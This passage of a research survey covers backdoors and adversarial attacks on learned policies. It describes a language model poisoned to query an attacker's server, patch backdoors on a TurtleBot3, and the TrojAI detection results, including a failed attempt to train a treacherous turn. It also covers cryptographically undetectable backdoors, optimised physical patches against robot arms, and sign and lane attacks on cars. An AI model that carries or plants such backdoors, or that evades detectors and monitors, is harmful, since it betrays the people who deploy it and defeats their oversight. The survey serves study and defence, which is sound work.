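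Later training by an honest developer might even strengthen a backdoor. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) considers a language model that has learned from poisoned examples to send certain questions to an attacker's server and use the reply in its answer. If questions that trigger this behavior are common enough in the developer's own reinforcement learning, that training can reinforce it even if no one has altered the rewards.

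### A backdoor on a physical robot

Most of this evidence comes from simulations where the attacker controls everything the policy observes. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, January 2026) tested backdoors on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser range finder (LiDAR). The robot had to cross a room without hitting obstacles. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor, meant to make the robot turn left, turn right, stop or drive straight ahead towards an obstacle.

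An attacker can put a patch in front of the camera but can't control the LiDAR readings, which change as the robot moves. The policy uses camera and LiDAR data together, so its overall input differs each time the patch appears. If the patch appeared during training mostly when the nearest wall was two metres away, the network may have learned to respond to it only alongside similar LiDAR readings and to ignore it when a wall is close.

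The researchers therefore trained the policy on a family of patches from an image generator instead of a single fixed patch. They also varied the patches' brightness, size and angle, and inserted them at the steps that most influenced learning. All the attacks in the table used the same variations in appearance and altered 5% of training steps. PPO and TRPO are training algorithms.

| Attack | Reached goal, no patch (PPO) | Patch worked (PPO) | Reached goal, no patch (TRPO) | Patch worked (TRPO) |
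|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| Varied patches | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

SleeperNets, which had a 100% success rate in six simulated tasks, did worst on the real robot. Its guarantee concerns the rewards in training and doesn't ensure that a network will recognise a printed patch from a new angle. The paper does not state the number of trials, so small differences in the table may be due to chance, but the gap between 21% and 84% probably isn't. It also doesn't report how often a normal robot would have made the same movement at that spot.

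The explanation about LiDAR is plausible but unproven. Training with a fixed patch also covers whatever LiDAR readings occur, so it isn't obvious why varying the patch should make the policy less sensitive to them. Varied patches could instead be easier to recognise under different lighting. Success fell from 83.5% to 43.4% when a single patch was used and the rest of the method stayed the same, which shows that variety helps but not why it does. A test with the LiDAR readings held constant would help settle the question.

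The attack also needs more access than the paper's threat model allows. The attacker is supposed to be able only to add patches to a small share of the training data, but the method also trains the policy directly to perform the chosen movement when it sees a patch, which requires control of the training code. This extra access could account for some of the method's lead over the earlier attacks, though the single-patch version had the same access and still did worse than BadRL.

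*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists other backdoors for robots, some of them tested on physical arms but most only in simulation. (Some printed patches fool policies that nobody has tampered with, which is a different attack.)

### How plausible the access is

Liu and colleagues object that anyone who can rewrite a policy's observations and rewards already has too much access to need a backdoor. This is a fair criticism of attacks that also require editing the camera feed after deployment, but it is less convincing when the trigger is a printed patch or an opponent's move. A backdoor keeps working after the attacker has lost access to the training machine, and it can end up in systems the attacker could never reach. For example, a contractor who spends a month on a training project might leave behind a backdoored policy that a company then installs in thousands of vehicles.

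It is easiest to see how an attacker could get this access when a developer uses someone else's work. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Plan2Cleanse* that developers increasingly take trained policies from vendors and public repositories to save money. An attacker who edits a policy's weights might only need to upload the altered copy under a similar name and wait for someone to download it. Companies that train their own policies, such as Meta and Alibaba, are less exposed to this, but they could still have a dishonest employee or a compromised software library.

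Attackers have already used some of these routes for purposes other than changing a policy's decisions. Vyas and colleagues cite two ordinary software attacks, a malicious package that posed as a component of the PyTorch machine-learning library and a backdoor hidden in a widely used compression tool. A blog post by the security firm AISLE, *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, describes PoisonGPT, a language model that its makers uploaded to a public hub as a demonstration. It looked like the original model but spread a falsehood.

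There seems to be no well-documented case of a backdoored decision policy found in use. Researchers made all the ones described above, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reports that a US research programme built others to test detection methods. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because a backdoor causes no incident until someone triggers it, and the resulting incident could easily pass for an accident.

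## Detecting backdoors in a finished policy

A company that buys a trained policy usually receives a file of weights and little information about how the seller produced it. Ordinary test runs won't expose a backdoor unless the trigger appears in them. The buyer can instead look for statistical traces in the weights, try to reconstruct the trigger, or monitor the policy during use and intervene when it behaves strangely.

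*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020 and tested the first two approaches on a large scale. Government evaluators trained clean and backdoored models of many kinds and gave research teams some labelled examples. The teams submitted detectors to a server, which tested them on models the teams had never seen. The main score was the ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

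### The test policies

The evaluators planted backdoors in policies by changing the reward whenever a trigger was present. In LavaWorld, the simplest task, an agent crosses a grid to reach a green square and dies if it steps into lava. The agent sees only the 7 × 7 squares in front of it, encoded as small whole numbers. The trigger multiplied these numbers by one constant and added another. When it was present, the agent earned its reward for entering lava. To use this trigger, an attacker would have to intercept the data between the sensor and the network.

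In a later version, the lava squares appeared at random, and the trigger was five of them in the shape of a cross. Such a cross can occur by chance, though rarely, so a defender can't screen it out as an impossible observation. An attacker could create one by rearranging the environment, without touching the sensors. After seeing the cross, the backdoored agent headed for the lava that formed it.

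Another task required memory. The agent saw an object in a room, went down a corridor and had to turn towards the matching object at the end. The walls were randomly coloured, and a particular pattern of colours made a backdoored agent choose the wrong object. In the most complex task, a simulated wheeled vehicle had to reach a target and avoid an obstacle while other objects wandered around it. If those objects took up certain positions, such as flanking or tailing the vehicle, a backdoored agent drove it at the obstacle.

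The evaluators also tried to produce concealment through ordinary training, without planting it. They looked for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *treacherous turn*, in which an agent behaves well while people can still stop it and pursues another goal once they can't. They built simple environments where a signal or a second agent acted as the observer, and set the rewards so that a policy would earn more by making such a turn. No policy learned to do so, though it was easy to plant the same behaviour with poisoned data or imitation learning. The failed attempt is weak evidence about larger systems, since a small policy in a simple world may never find a strategy that is rewarded only after several coordinated steps.

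### Statistics of the weights

Training a backdoor into a network changes its weights, and the changes can follow a pattern even if nobody knows the trigger. Weight analysis searches for that pattern in four steps:

1. Collect many policies already known to be clean or backdoored.
2. Summarise each layer's weights with statistics such as the mean, the largest value and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its inputs in different directions.
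3. Train an ordinary classifier to separate the two groups using these statistics.
4. Compute the same statistics for the suspect policy and run the classifier on them.

Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the positions of the weights but not the policy's behaviour. A detector that compares weights position by position can therefore fail on networks that started from different random weights. On one set of small image classifiers, sorting the weights before comparing them raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87.

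Weight analysis is fast. One team's detector examined all the test policies in about 10 minutes for LavaWorld, where it scored 0.99, and about 17 minutes for the random-lava version, where it scored 0.95. But the teams had over 200 labelled policies for each of these tasks, from the same source as the test policies. The buyer of a single warehouse robot would have to train hundreds of comparable policies, some with backdoors, and guess what kind of backdoor an attacker would choose.

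According to Reese and colleagues, detection also tends to get harder as networks grow, because many tiny changes spread across a large network can add up to a strong backdoor. Detection yields only a probability and doesn't reveal the trigger, so the buyer can't confirm an alarm by trying the trigger out.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, can produce evidence that a buyer can check. The basic version for images works like this:

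1. Pick an action that an attacker might want, such as turning left.
2. Use gradients, as in the observation attacks described earlier, to search for one small pattern that makes the policy turn left on many different clean images.
3. Repeat the search for every other action.
4. Compare the patterns.

A large enough pattern can push almost any network towards any action. A planted trigger stands out because it is small and works in nearly every image. If making the delivery robot turn right takes a pattern covering a third of the image, but making it turn left takes nine pixels, the nine pixels are suspicious. The buyer can paste them into new images to see whether they still work.

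Searching a model for backdoors can be slow. For models that locate objects in images, several existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, when the TrojAI programme allowed 10 minutes. One TrojAI team cut the search time to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early.

The basic method also assumes a small, consistent trigger, but a policy's trigger can be a flanking manoeuvre, which a defender can't paste into a picture, or an opponent's pause, which lasts for several steps. One of the programme's most successful methods for policies measures how much each part of a clean observation pushes the policy towards or away from each action, without reconstructing a trigger. In an example from LavaWorld, nearby lava pushed a clean agent away but not a backdoored one, even with no trigger in view, presumably because training had sometimes rewarded the backdoored agent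 for stepping into lava. A detector built on these sensitivities scored 0.99 on LavaWorld and, without any adjustment, 0.98 on the random-lava version. This is encouraging because many of the programme's image detectors did poorly on models from other rounds.

### How well the detectors did

The table shows mean scores for three of the policy tests.

| Task | Policies | Detectors in the average | Mean ROC-AUC |
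|---|---|---|---|
| Random lava | 296 | 19 | 0.989 |
| Memory | 48 | 17 | 0.947 |
| Simulated vehicle | 80 | 8 | 0.950 |

These averages include only detectors that passed a performance threshold, so they describe the better entries, not the typical one. In a round that used language models trained to follow instructions, the submitted detectors scored below 0.6, little better than guessing. Two teams had scored a perfect 1.00 in an earlier language-model round, but that round contained only 12 models.

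Policies that did their ordinary task well were harder to classify. In the memory task, the detectors were right 94.9% of the time about policies with an average clean reward below 0.915, and 85.4% of the time about the rest. The first group contained only eight policies, but accuracy also fell in the vehicle task, from 93.9% for other policies to 84.5% for those that succeeded at least 98.5% of the time in one of the test environments. Buyers prefer policies with high scores, so detectors may do worst on the policies that people are most likely to deploy.

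The mean scores also hide some individual failures. Only 5 of the 17 detectors classified one of the memory policies correctly.

### Why most alarms could be false

The TrojAI test sets contained many backdoored models, but backdoors may be rare among the policies that companies buy. Suppose 1 policy in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of clean policies. Among 100,000 policies, it catches 90 of the 100 with backdoors and wrongly flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, are correct.

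This detector would have a ROC-AUC of about 0.98, close to the average in the random-lava test, if the scores for clean and backdoored policies followed bell curves of equal width. For even half of its alarms to be correct while it still caught 90% of backdoors, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%. A test set of 48 policies, or even 296, is too small to measure a rate that low.

A second detector with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. About 24% of the policies flagged by both would then have backdoors. But two detectors trained on the same examples probably make many of the same mistakes.

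The figure of 1 in 1,000 is invented, and the real figure depends on where the policy came from. If a buyer already has reason to think that 1 in 10 of a supplier's policies has a backdoor, the same alarm is correct two times out of three. In the original example, a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500.

### Natural trojans

Some false alarms reveal real faults, because a network can learn a shortcut from ordinary data that an attacker can exploit just like a planted trigger. Researchers call such a shortcut a *natural trojan*. Reese and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that learns to associate cows with grassy backgrounds.

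Captured bias and adversarial attack overlap here. If the delivery robot has learned to follow painted kerbs, as in the earlier example, it is biased against districts where the kerbs are unpainted. Anyone who notices the habit can also exploit it by painting a line that leads the robot into the canal.

A TrojAI method called Ex-Ray is designed to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones in image classifiers. It identifies the internal features that normally distinguish two classes, then checks whether a reconstructed trigger relies on the same features. A pattern that makes the classifier mistake deer for horses is probably natural if it adds features that real horses have, and more likely planted if it is something unrelated, such as a white square. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17–41%.

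The distinction between a planted backdoor and a shortcut learned from the training data matters to a buyer deciding whether to trust a supplier, but less to one deciding whether a robot is safe to put on the street. A search for backdoors can also uncover biases that an average score would miss. More varied training data may fix a shortcut, while a planted trigger casts doubt on everything else from the same source.

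### Defences during use

Once a backdoor is detected, removing it completely without harming normal performance is still an unsolved problem, according to Reese and colleagues, because part of it may remain after the repair. The safest response is to discard the policy. A buyer who can't do that, or who isn't sure there is a backdoor, can try to limit the damage while the policy runs.

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, clean each observation before the policy receives it. They collect observations from an environment without triggers and find the main directions in which these observations vary, which together form a "safe subspace". They project every new observation onto that subspace, which removes anything outside it. For example, if the top left corner of the screen is always black in normal play, the projection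 erases a white square there. They prove that, with enough clean observations, the protected policy performs almost as well as the best policy even when triggers appear. The proof assumes that the trigger lies outside the safe subspace, but a trigger such as a cross made of ordinary lava squares could easily lie inside it.

SHINE, a method from 2024, instead reconstructs the trigger from recorded episodes and retrains the policy to ignore it. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, compared both methods with their own, which watches the policy's action probabilities. It works as follows:

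1. Record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each action's probability in clean runs.
2. At every step of a live run, calculate a drift score, ½ Σ ((p − μ)/σ)², where p is an action's current probability and the sum runs over all actions.
3. Flag the step if its score is higher than 95% of the scores from clean runs.
4. After five flagged steps in a row, replace the policy's action, with probability one half, by the action that was most common at the same point in the clean runs.

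Suppose a robot can only brake or drive on, and its probability of braking in clean runs averages 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the probability of braking rises to 0.40, the probabilities of braking and driving on are each six standard deviations from their means, and the drift score is 36.

The table gives average scores in three Atari games, first without the trigger and then with it.

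| Defence | Breakout | Space Invaders | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 445 / 33 | 722 / 114 | 1,663 / 141 |
| Subspace projection (Bharti) | 212 / 221 | 282 / 429 | 902 / 825 |
| SHINE | 506 / 571 | 880 / 952 | – |
| BehaviorGuard | 465 / 518 | 775 / 783 | 1,673 / 1,656 |

Subspace projection limited the damage from the trigger but cut the ordinary score by roughly half or more. SHINE scored highest in the two games with results for it, but it took 6.75 hours in a timing test, compared with 35 minutes for BehaviorGuard. It also did less well against newer attacks with normal-looking rewards or triggers spread over several steps. Chen and colleagues could not reproduce SHINE's published performance, even after using the official code and corresponding with its first author.

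BehaviorGuard's replacement actions may not work well outside games, because the replacement is the most common action at that time step. This is a reasonable guess in an Atari game that unfolds in much the same way each time, but a delivery robot could be anywhere at a given step. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs recalibration when conditions change, and they have not tested it against attackers who deliberately keep the drift small.

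*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) needs only the policy's observations and actions to check for a backdoor, not its weights or probabilities. Guo and Huang record 20,000 episodes in a clean environment and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a measure of uncertainty with each prediction. Behaviour unlike anything in the recordings produces high uncertainty. The model takes complete episodes as input, but a live monitor has to work before the episode ends. PolicyGuard therefore joins the events so far to the endings of many recorded episodes, calculates the uncertainty at the current step for each combination, and averages the middle half of the results.

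Across seven games, PolicyGuard's average ROC-AUC was 0.856 for image triggers and 0.859 for triggers in an opponent's behaviour. STRIP, an older method, scored 0.900 on image triggers, but it needs the policy's action probabilities. The researchers then hard-coded the backdoor as a separate program that takes over when the trigger appears. STRIP's score dropped to 0.482, while PolicyGuard scored 0.868 on image triggers and SHINE scored 0.826.

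PolicyGuard was also tested against attackers who used its own uncertainty model to choose less conspicuous actions. In two games, these attackers had to poison over 40% of the training data for the backdoor to work at all, and the resulting policies played badly and still looked suspicious. This is encouraging, though there may be other ways to evade the monitor.

False alarms are a bigger problem for a monitor that judges every step. Against a recent image-trigger attack, PolicyGuard caught 75–80% of the backdoored steps but also flagged about 10% of normal ones. A robot making ten decisions a second would get about one false alarm per second. It couldn't stop for each one, so in practice it would have to wait for several alarms close together before stopping, which would give a fast backdoor more time to act.

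Plan2Cleanse, a method from Chen and colleagues, searches for triggers before deployment. It uses a simulator to build a tree of the attacker's possible action sequences, concentrating on those that lower the policy's return most. It then replays the most damaging sequences to confirm that they work. During use, if an opponent's action is close to a known trigger, the method simulates several alternatives to the policy's next action and picks the one with the best predicted return.

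Plan2Cleanse found triggers over 99% of the time in contests between simulated humanoids. In a simulated mobile network with a stealthy backdoor, it raised the detection rate by more than 61 percentage points. Replanning raised the victim's win rate in the humanoid contests from 35% to 53%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers. It also needs a reasonably accurate simulator. Because it treats any sequence that badly lowers the return as a trigger, it may pick up weaknesses that nobody planted, like those of the robots in Gleave and colleagues' experiments. By default, it would overlook a backdoor that causes harm without reducing the return, such as one that makes a stock policy favour a particular supplier at no extra cost to the retailer.

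### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no detector can find certain backdoors in a practical amount of computing time.

One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a string of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. The attacker modifies the model to check whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives the attacker's chosen output, and otherwise it behaves exactly as before. A tester who can only submit inputs and look at the outputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference. This construction works for any classifier, and an attacker could wrap a policy with discrete actions in the same way. PolicyGuard's hard-coded backdoors are a cruder version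 of this. Someone who read the model's code could find the check. Camera noise would also probably corrupt a signature printed on a wall, so the attacker would need digital access to the observations.

Goldwasser and colleagues' other main result covers certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. An attacker can choose those numbers so that they look random but contain a backdoor. No efficient test can distinguish the finished network from one without a backdoor, even if the buyer has full access to the weights and training data. The researchers did not prove this for the deep networks used in most learned policies, and the backdoors that TrojAI's teams detected were far less sophisticated.

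Neither result rules out detecting a backdoor when someone uses it, because the policy's behaviour has to change at that point. But the second result shows that checking the training data and code may not be enough. Its attacker runs the normal training procedure on clean data and tampers only with the random numbers, so buyers who wanted to exclude this backdoor would have to generate the random numbers themselves and repeat the training.

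## Attacks on robots and vehicles in the physical world

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker's changes reached the policy as designed. A printed sticker gives an attacker much less control. The robot sees it from changing angles and distances, the printer and the camera both alter its colours, and the robot's own arm may cover half of it. If the robot also has a laser range finder, as the TurtleBot3 did, the sticker's pattern does not affect the range finder's readings.

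### Optimising over many views

Attackers prepare for this variation with *expectation over transformation*. They look for the patch p that does the most harm on average,

p* = argmax_p E[harm(o with t(p) pasted in)],

where o is a camera image, t is a random change of angle, size or lighting, and E averages over both. The search repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of recorded camera images.
2. Paste the current patch into each one after a random transformation.
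3. Measure how far the policy's output moves, and use gradients to find how each colour in the patch affects it.
4. Shift the colours in the direction that does the most harm across the whole batch.

In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) rotated their patch by up to 30 degrees either way, resized it by up to 10%, placed it anywhere in the image, and slightly varied the perspective and lighting.

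Suppose patch A makes a robot fail every time from one camera angle but only 20% of the time from nine others, while patch B makes it fail 70% of the time from all ten. An attacker who tests only the first angle might choose A, but B is far more useful against a moving robot because its average failure rate is 70%, compared with 28% for A. No budget ε limits the patch's colours. The main limit is its size, and in simulation Zhang and colleagues let it cover 5% of the image.

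### Vision-language-action models

Much of the recent work targets *vision-language-action* (VLA) models. These policies produce movements from camera images, a written instruction such as "put the bottle in the pot" and usually the positions of the robot's joints. A typical action for one arm is seven numbers, with three for moving the gripper, three for rotating it and one for opening or closing it. Developers often take a model already trained on images and text and train it further to imitate recorded robot demonstrations. Many VLA models predict a short run of movements, called an action chunk, before using a new image. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, predicts eight steps, or 0.4 seconds of movement, at a time.

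The attacks described here change only the camera input, although an attacker can also tamper with the instruction. Most of the simulated tests use LIBERO, a benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. It has four suites of ten tasks, and the "Long" suite has the longest tasks.

### Patches in simulation

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, designed a square patch, 25 cm across, to go under an object the robot has to handle. They had full access to one policy, FastWAM, and optimised the patch to change that policy's internal activity as much as possible just before it produced an action. They tried the same patch on four other policies that they had not used to design it. Three of the five policies in the table are world action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. The figures in the table are average success rates over 400 simulated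 episodes.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (used to design the patch) | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% |

The random patch shows how much of the total drop comes from putting any strange square under the object. That share was over half for FastWAM but about a tenth for LaWAM.

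The attacker can also choose which object the robot mishandles. In six tasks with two movable objects, the team moved the patch from under the first object to under the second. The robots completed 7 of 300 episodes, but in 90% of the failures they had handled the first object correctly. The patch was much less effective at fixed spots on the table away from any particular object, where success rates were between 51% and 91%.

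A patch that looks like coloured noise might attract attention in a workplace. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary pictures in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. Their method starts with a harmless picture, partly covers it with noise and lets the generator remove the noise in small steps. After each step, the method adjusts the picture slightly towards one that makes the robot take an action the attacker has chosen, such as staying still or moving forward.

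OpenVLA failed 23.5% of simulated tasks without a patch and 39.5% with an ordinary picture in view. It failed every task when the attackers used its weights to design the patch, and 86.0% when they could only submit images and see the resulting actions. The second attack took about 200,000 queries per patch, so it would be more practical for someone with their own copy of the policy than for someone standing near a robot. These rates count failed tasks, and making a robot fail is easier than making it perform the attacker's chosen action throughout.

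### Trials on real robots

Several teams have tested their attacks outside simulation. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, printed a pattern on a ball with a radius of 3 cm and put it in the robot's workspace. They designed the pattern without using the policies' weights. At each step they chose a random change to the pattern, ran the task with that change and with its opposite, and adjusted the pattern towards whichever did more harm. This took about a week on one graphics processor. Across 13 simulated tasks, the ball lowered the average success rate by 31 to 40 percentage points, depending on the policy and the clutter in the scene.

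Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, studied a more limited attacker, who sees only the opening frames of a task and has to design one fixed patch for the rest of it. They printed an 18 cm square patch and mounted it facing the camera. The table compares their real-robot results with those for the ball and for the attention-grabbing patch from Zhang and colleagues.

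| Attack | Tasks | Trials per condition | Success, no attack | Success, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, RDT policy | Five, two-armed robot | Not reported | 43.2% | 17.6% |
| Ball, π0 policy | Five, two-armed robot | Not reported | 60.2% | 28.4% |
| Patch from opening frames | Bottle into pot | 50 | 72% | 12% |
| Patch from opening frames | Toy tiger between bowls | 50 | 58% | 8% |
| Attention patch | Three tabletop tasks | 100 | 72% | 23% |

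These drops are too large to be due to chance where the number of trials is known. It's less clear how much of the effect comes from the optimised pattern, since none of the three papers gives a real-robot success rate with a plain ball or an ordinary printed square. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a random patch raised OpenVLA's average failure rate from 23% to 50%.

The other physical evidence is more limited. Liu and colleagues printed their patches and found that they disrupted a real robot, but the main paper contains no success rates. Han and colleagues demonstrated their patch on one arm with one task, putting a slice of bread in a basket. The arm froze when the patch came into view, resumed when someone removed it and froze again when it returned. The columns headed "Physical" in their results table report simulator runs with patches designed on a model trained on real-world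 data.

### After the patch has gone

The bread-moving arm could resume its task because the patch had only made it stay still. A patch that makes a robot move wrongly may leave it somewhere its training never covered, so that its errors compound, as described for imitation learning. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured this in simulation by pasting a digital patch into the camera images. With the patch present throughout, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on the Long suite fell from 91% to 9%.

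The team then removed the patch at different moments and let the policy continue with clean images. The policy still succeeded in 78% of episodes when they removed the patch as soon as it began to affect the movements, but in only 36% when they removed it two seconds later.

To test whether any large error would have the same effect, the team also disturbed the robot's actions by equal amounts without an attack. The robot recovered in 90% of episodes after two seconds of errors in random directions, and in 87% after two seconds of errors in one constant direction. The optimised patch was therefore pushing the robot into unusually bad positions, though Wu and colleagues could not identify why they were so bad. No object left the workspace, and every failed episode ended because the robot ran out of time. A real robot with no deadline might have completed more of them.

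A defence also has to intervene quickly, for the same reason. The researchers trained a version of the policy to act correctly in positions that attacks had produced. Switching to this version 0.4 seconds after the attack took hold, with the patch still in view, raised the success rate from 8% to 47% on a selected set of recoverable episodes. Switching after two seconds raised it to 21%.

### The best defence so far

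Simple filters do little against these patches. In simulation, Wang and colleagues compressed each image as a JPEG or blurred it, and their attack's average success rate fell only from 81% to 79% or 80%.

Zhang and colleagues got much better results by working on the policy's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each part of an image contributes to the next action. Their patch draws attention to itself and away from the gripper and the target object. The defence uses two copies of the policy. A frozen "teacher" receives the clean image, and a "student" receives the same image with a disturbance. Training adjusts the student's image-processing part until its attention and its internal description of the relevant objects match the teacher's. The finished policy runs as fast as the original.

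On the real arm, the average success rate was 72% without an attack and 23% with the printed patch. The defence raised the rate with the same patch to 65%, compared with 41% for an earlier defence. In simulation, the defended policy failed 28.6% of tasks under attack, not much more than the 23.5% it failed without an attack.

The simulated test was harder in one respect, because the researchers designed a new patch against the defended policy, while on the real arm they reused the old one. But the new patch still aimed largely to capture the attention that the defence protects. The robust Walker robot described earlier looked almost invulnerable to that kind of attack and then failed badly against a different one. Printing a patch that has a different aim and is designed against the defended policy would better test whether the 65% figure can hold.

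### Walking robots

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), Shi, Zhang and colleagues attacked the learned walking controller of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The controller had worked well underground in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition, and rarely failed in normal use.

The researchers trained attackers by reinforcement learning. The successful attacker was penalized for every moment the robot stayed up and rewarded for making it tilt, shake or strain its motors. An attacker trained with the usual reward of −r, which favors lowering the controller's return, made the robot follow its speed commands badly but did not knock it over. To keep the attack realistic, the researchers limited how far and how fast each input could change, and discouraged abrupt swings from one extreme to the other.

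On flat ground, the attacker made the real robot lose its balance by sending awkward movement commands and shifting the robot's estimate of its own orientation by at most 3 degrees. The team stopped the trial before the robot could damage itself. The attack failed with a limit of 2 degrees, both in simulation and on the robot. The orientation estimate can be wrong by almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor even without an attack, so ordinary errors overlap with the dangerous range. But the errors had to come in a particular sequence, and neither the commands nor the orientation errors were enough alone.

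Standard tests would have missed weaknesses like this. In simulation, the team applied four common push tests to a robot running a simpler controller, and it never fell in 1,000 trials. The learned attacker, with the same maximum force, knocked the robot over every time. The team also gave 100 volunteers with a robotics background five minutes each to topple it with a joystick, and three succeeded.

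Retraining helped the ANYmal controller more than it helped KataGo. Shi and colleagues continued the controller's training with a 5% chance of meeting the attacker, and newly trained attackers then could not topple the robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The retrained controller followed commands about as accurately as before. *Keep on Going* (2025) applies a related form of adversarial training to a Unitree G1 humanoid.

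Repeating this attack on a working robot would require access to its software. The study is more useful for finding rare combinations of natural errors than for predicting what criminals will do.

### Signs and road surfaces

An attacker can use altered road signs to attack a car without having access to it. In *Rogue Signs* (2018), researchers printed altered traffic signs and drove towards them at about 10 mph with a camera behind the windscreen. The researchers' own recognition system, not a car maker's, misread one type of altered sign in 95.74% of the frames in which it detected a sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled the recognition system of a commercial car in real driving.

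In later tests on more cars, attacks succeeded much less often. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried to hide STOP signs and 25 mph signs from four car models, all from best-selling brands in the US. They designed their stickers on publicly available recognition models because car makers keep theirs secret. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, method and public model, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

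One likely reason is that these cars remember a recognised sign until they have driven past it. A hiding attack therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car might recognise the sign. If a sticker works 90% of the time at each of ten independent moments, it hides the sign on only 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of approaches. The same memory helps fake signs, because one false detection is enough. With a 10% chance at each of the ten moments, a fake sign succeeds on 65% of approaches. The team's car tests mainly covered hiding attacks, so the low success rate is weak evidence about fake signs.

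Other attacks target the software that keeps a car in its lane. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) introduced a patch that looks like a dirty road repair. The patch preserves any lane lines it covers, and its pattern is darker than the lines, so that a human driver sees nothing odd. According to *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021), cars that cross the patch drift out of their lane.

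The road patch requires access to the lane-keeping model's weights and a fair amount of work on a public road. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes two simpler tricks that misled a Tesla Model S. One team put a few small stickers on a road without lane markings, and another used a drone to project false lines at night. The paper rates them as less effective than the patch but more worrying because they are easy to carry out.

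### Cones on robotaxis

In July 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped Waymo and Cruise robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars stayed stopped until someone removed the cone. This is the best-known interference with self-driving cars outside research, and it used no optimisation. A group called Safe Street Rebel spread the idea through online videos to protest against the companies' plans to expand in the city.

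Putting a traffic cone on a driverless car's bonnet is an attack in the broad sense, since somebody deliberately changes what the car senses to stop it from working. The attacker needs no access to the software and no practice runs. The attack exploits caution that the designers presumably wanted, as does a pedestrian who blocks a robotaxi by standing in front of it.

### Demonstrations and incidents

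About a dozen of the research projects described above, including the TurtleBot3 backdoor, tested their attacks on real robots, cars or cameras. There seems to be no well-documented case of anyone outside research using an optimised patch, object or sign against a robot or vehicle. Obstruction has happened many times, though nobody appears to have a reliable count.

The two also differ in severity. A cone stops a car and delays traffic, whereas a car that misses a STOP sign or leaves its lane could kill someone. Researchers have produced those failures under controlled conditions, though, taking care that nobody gets hurt.

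One explanation for the gap is that researchers have overstated the danger. Most of the sign attacks failed on commercial cars, and anyone who wants to cause a crash can remove a STOP sign or throw something onto the road. Companies have sold driverless rides in California since 2022, so if printed patterns were an easy way to cause trouble, somebody would probably have used one by now.

The other explanation is that it's too early to tell. VLA-controlled arms are still mostly in laboratories and trials, so few people have had the opportunity or a reason to attack one. An attack could also go unnoticed. In the real-robot tests, undefended arms failed between 28% and 57% of the time without any attack, so an operator used to that failure rate would have little reason to suspect that a patterned ball had caused a failed grasp.

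The first explanation fits cars better, especially for attempts to hide signs, because researchers have tested several commercial models and the public has had access to them for years. The second fits VLA-controlled arms, because attacks designed on one policy already transfer to others in simulation, the printed versions work on real arms, and there is hardly any record of public use to compare with those results.

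## Language-model agents as deployed policies

The VLA models in the previous section turn a written instruction into robot arm movements. A language-model agent is a similar policy, but it mostly reads text and acts by writing. To process an expenses claim, for example, it might open an email, read the attached receipt, fill in a form and message the accounts department.

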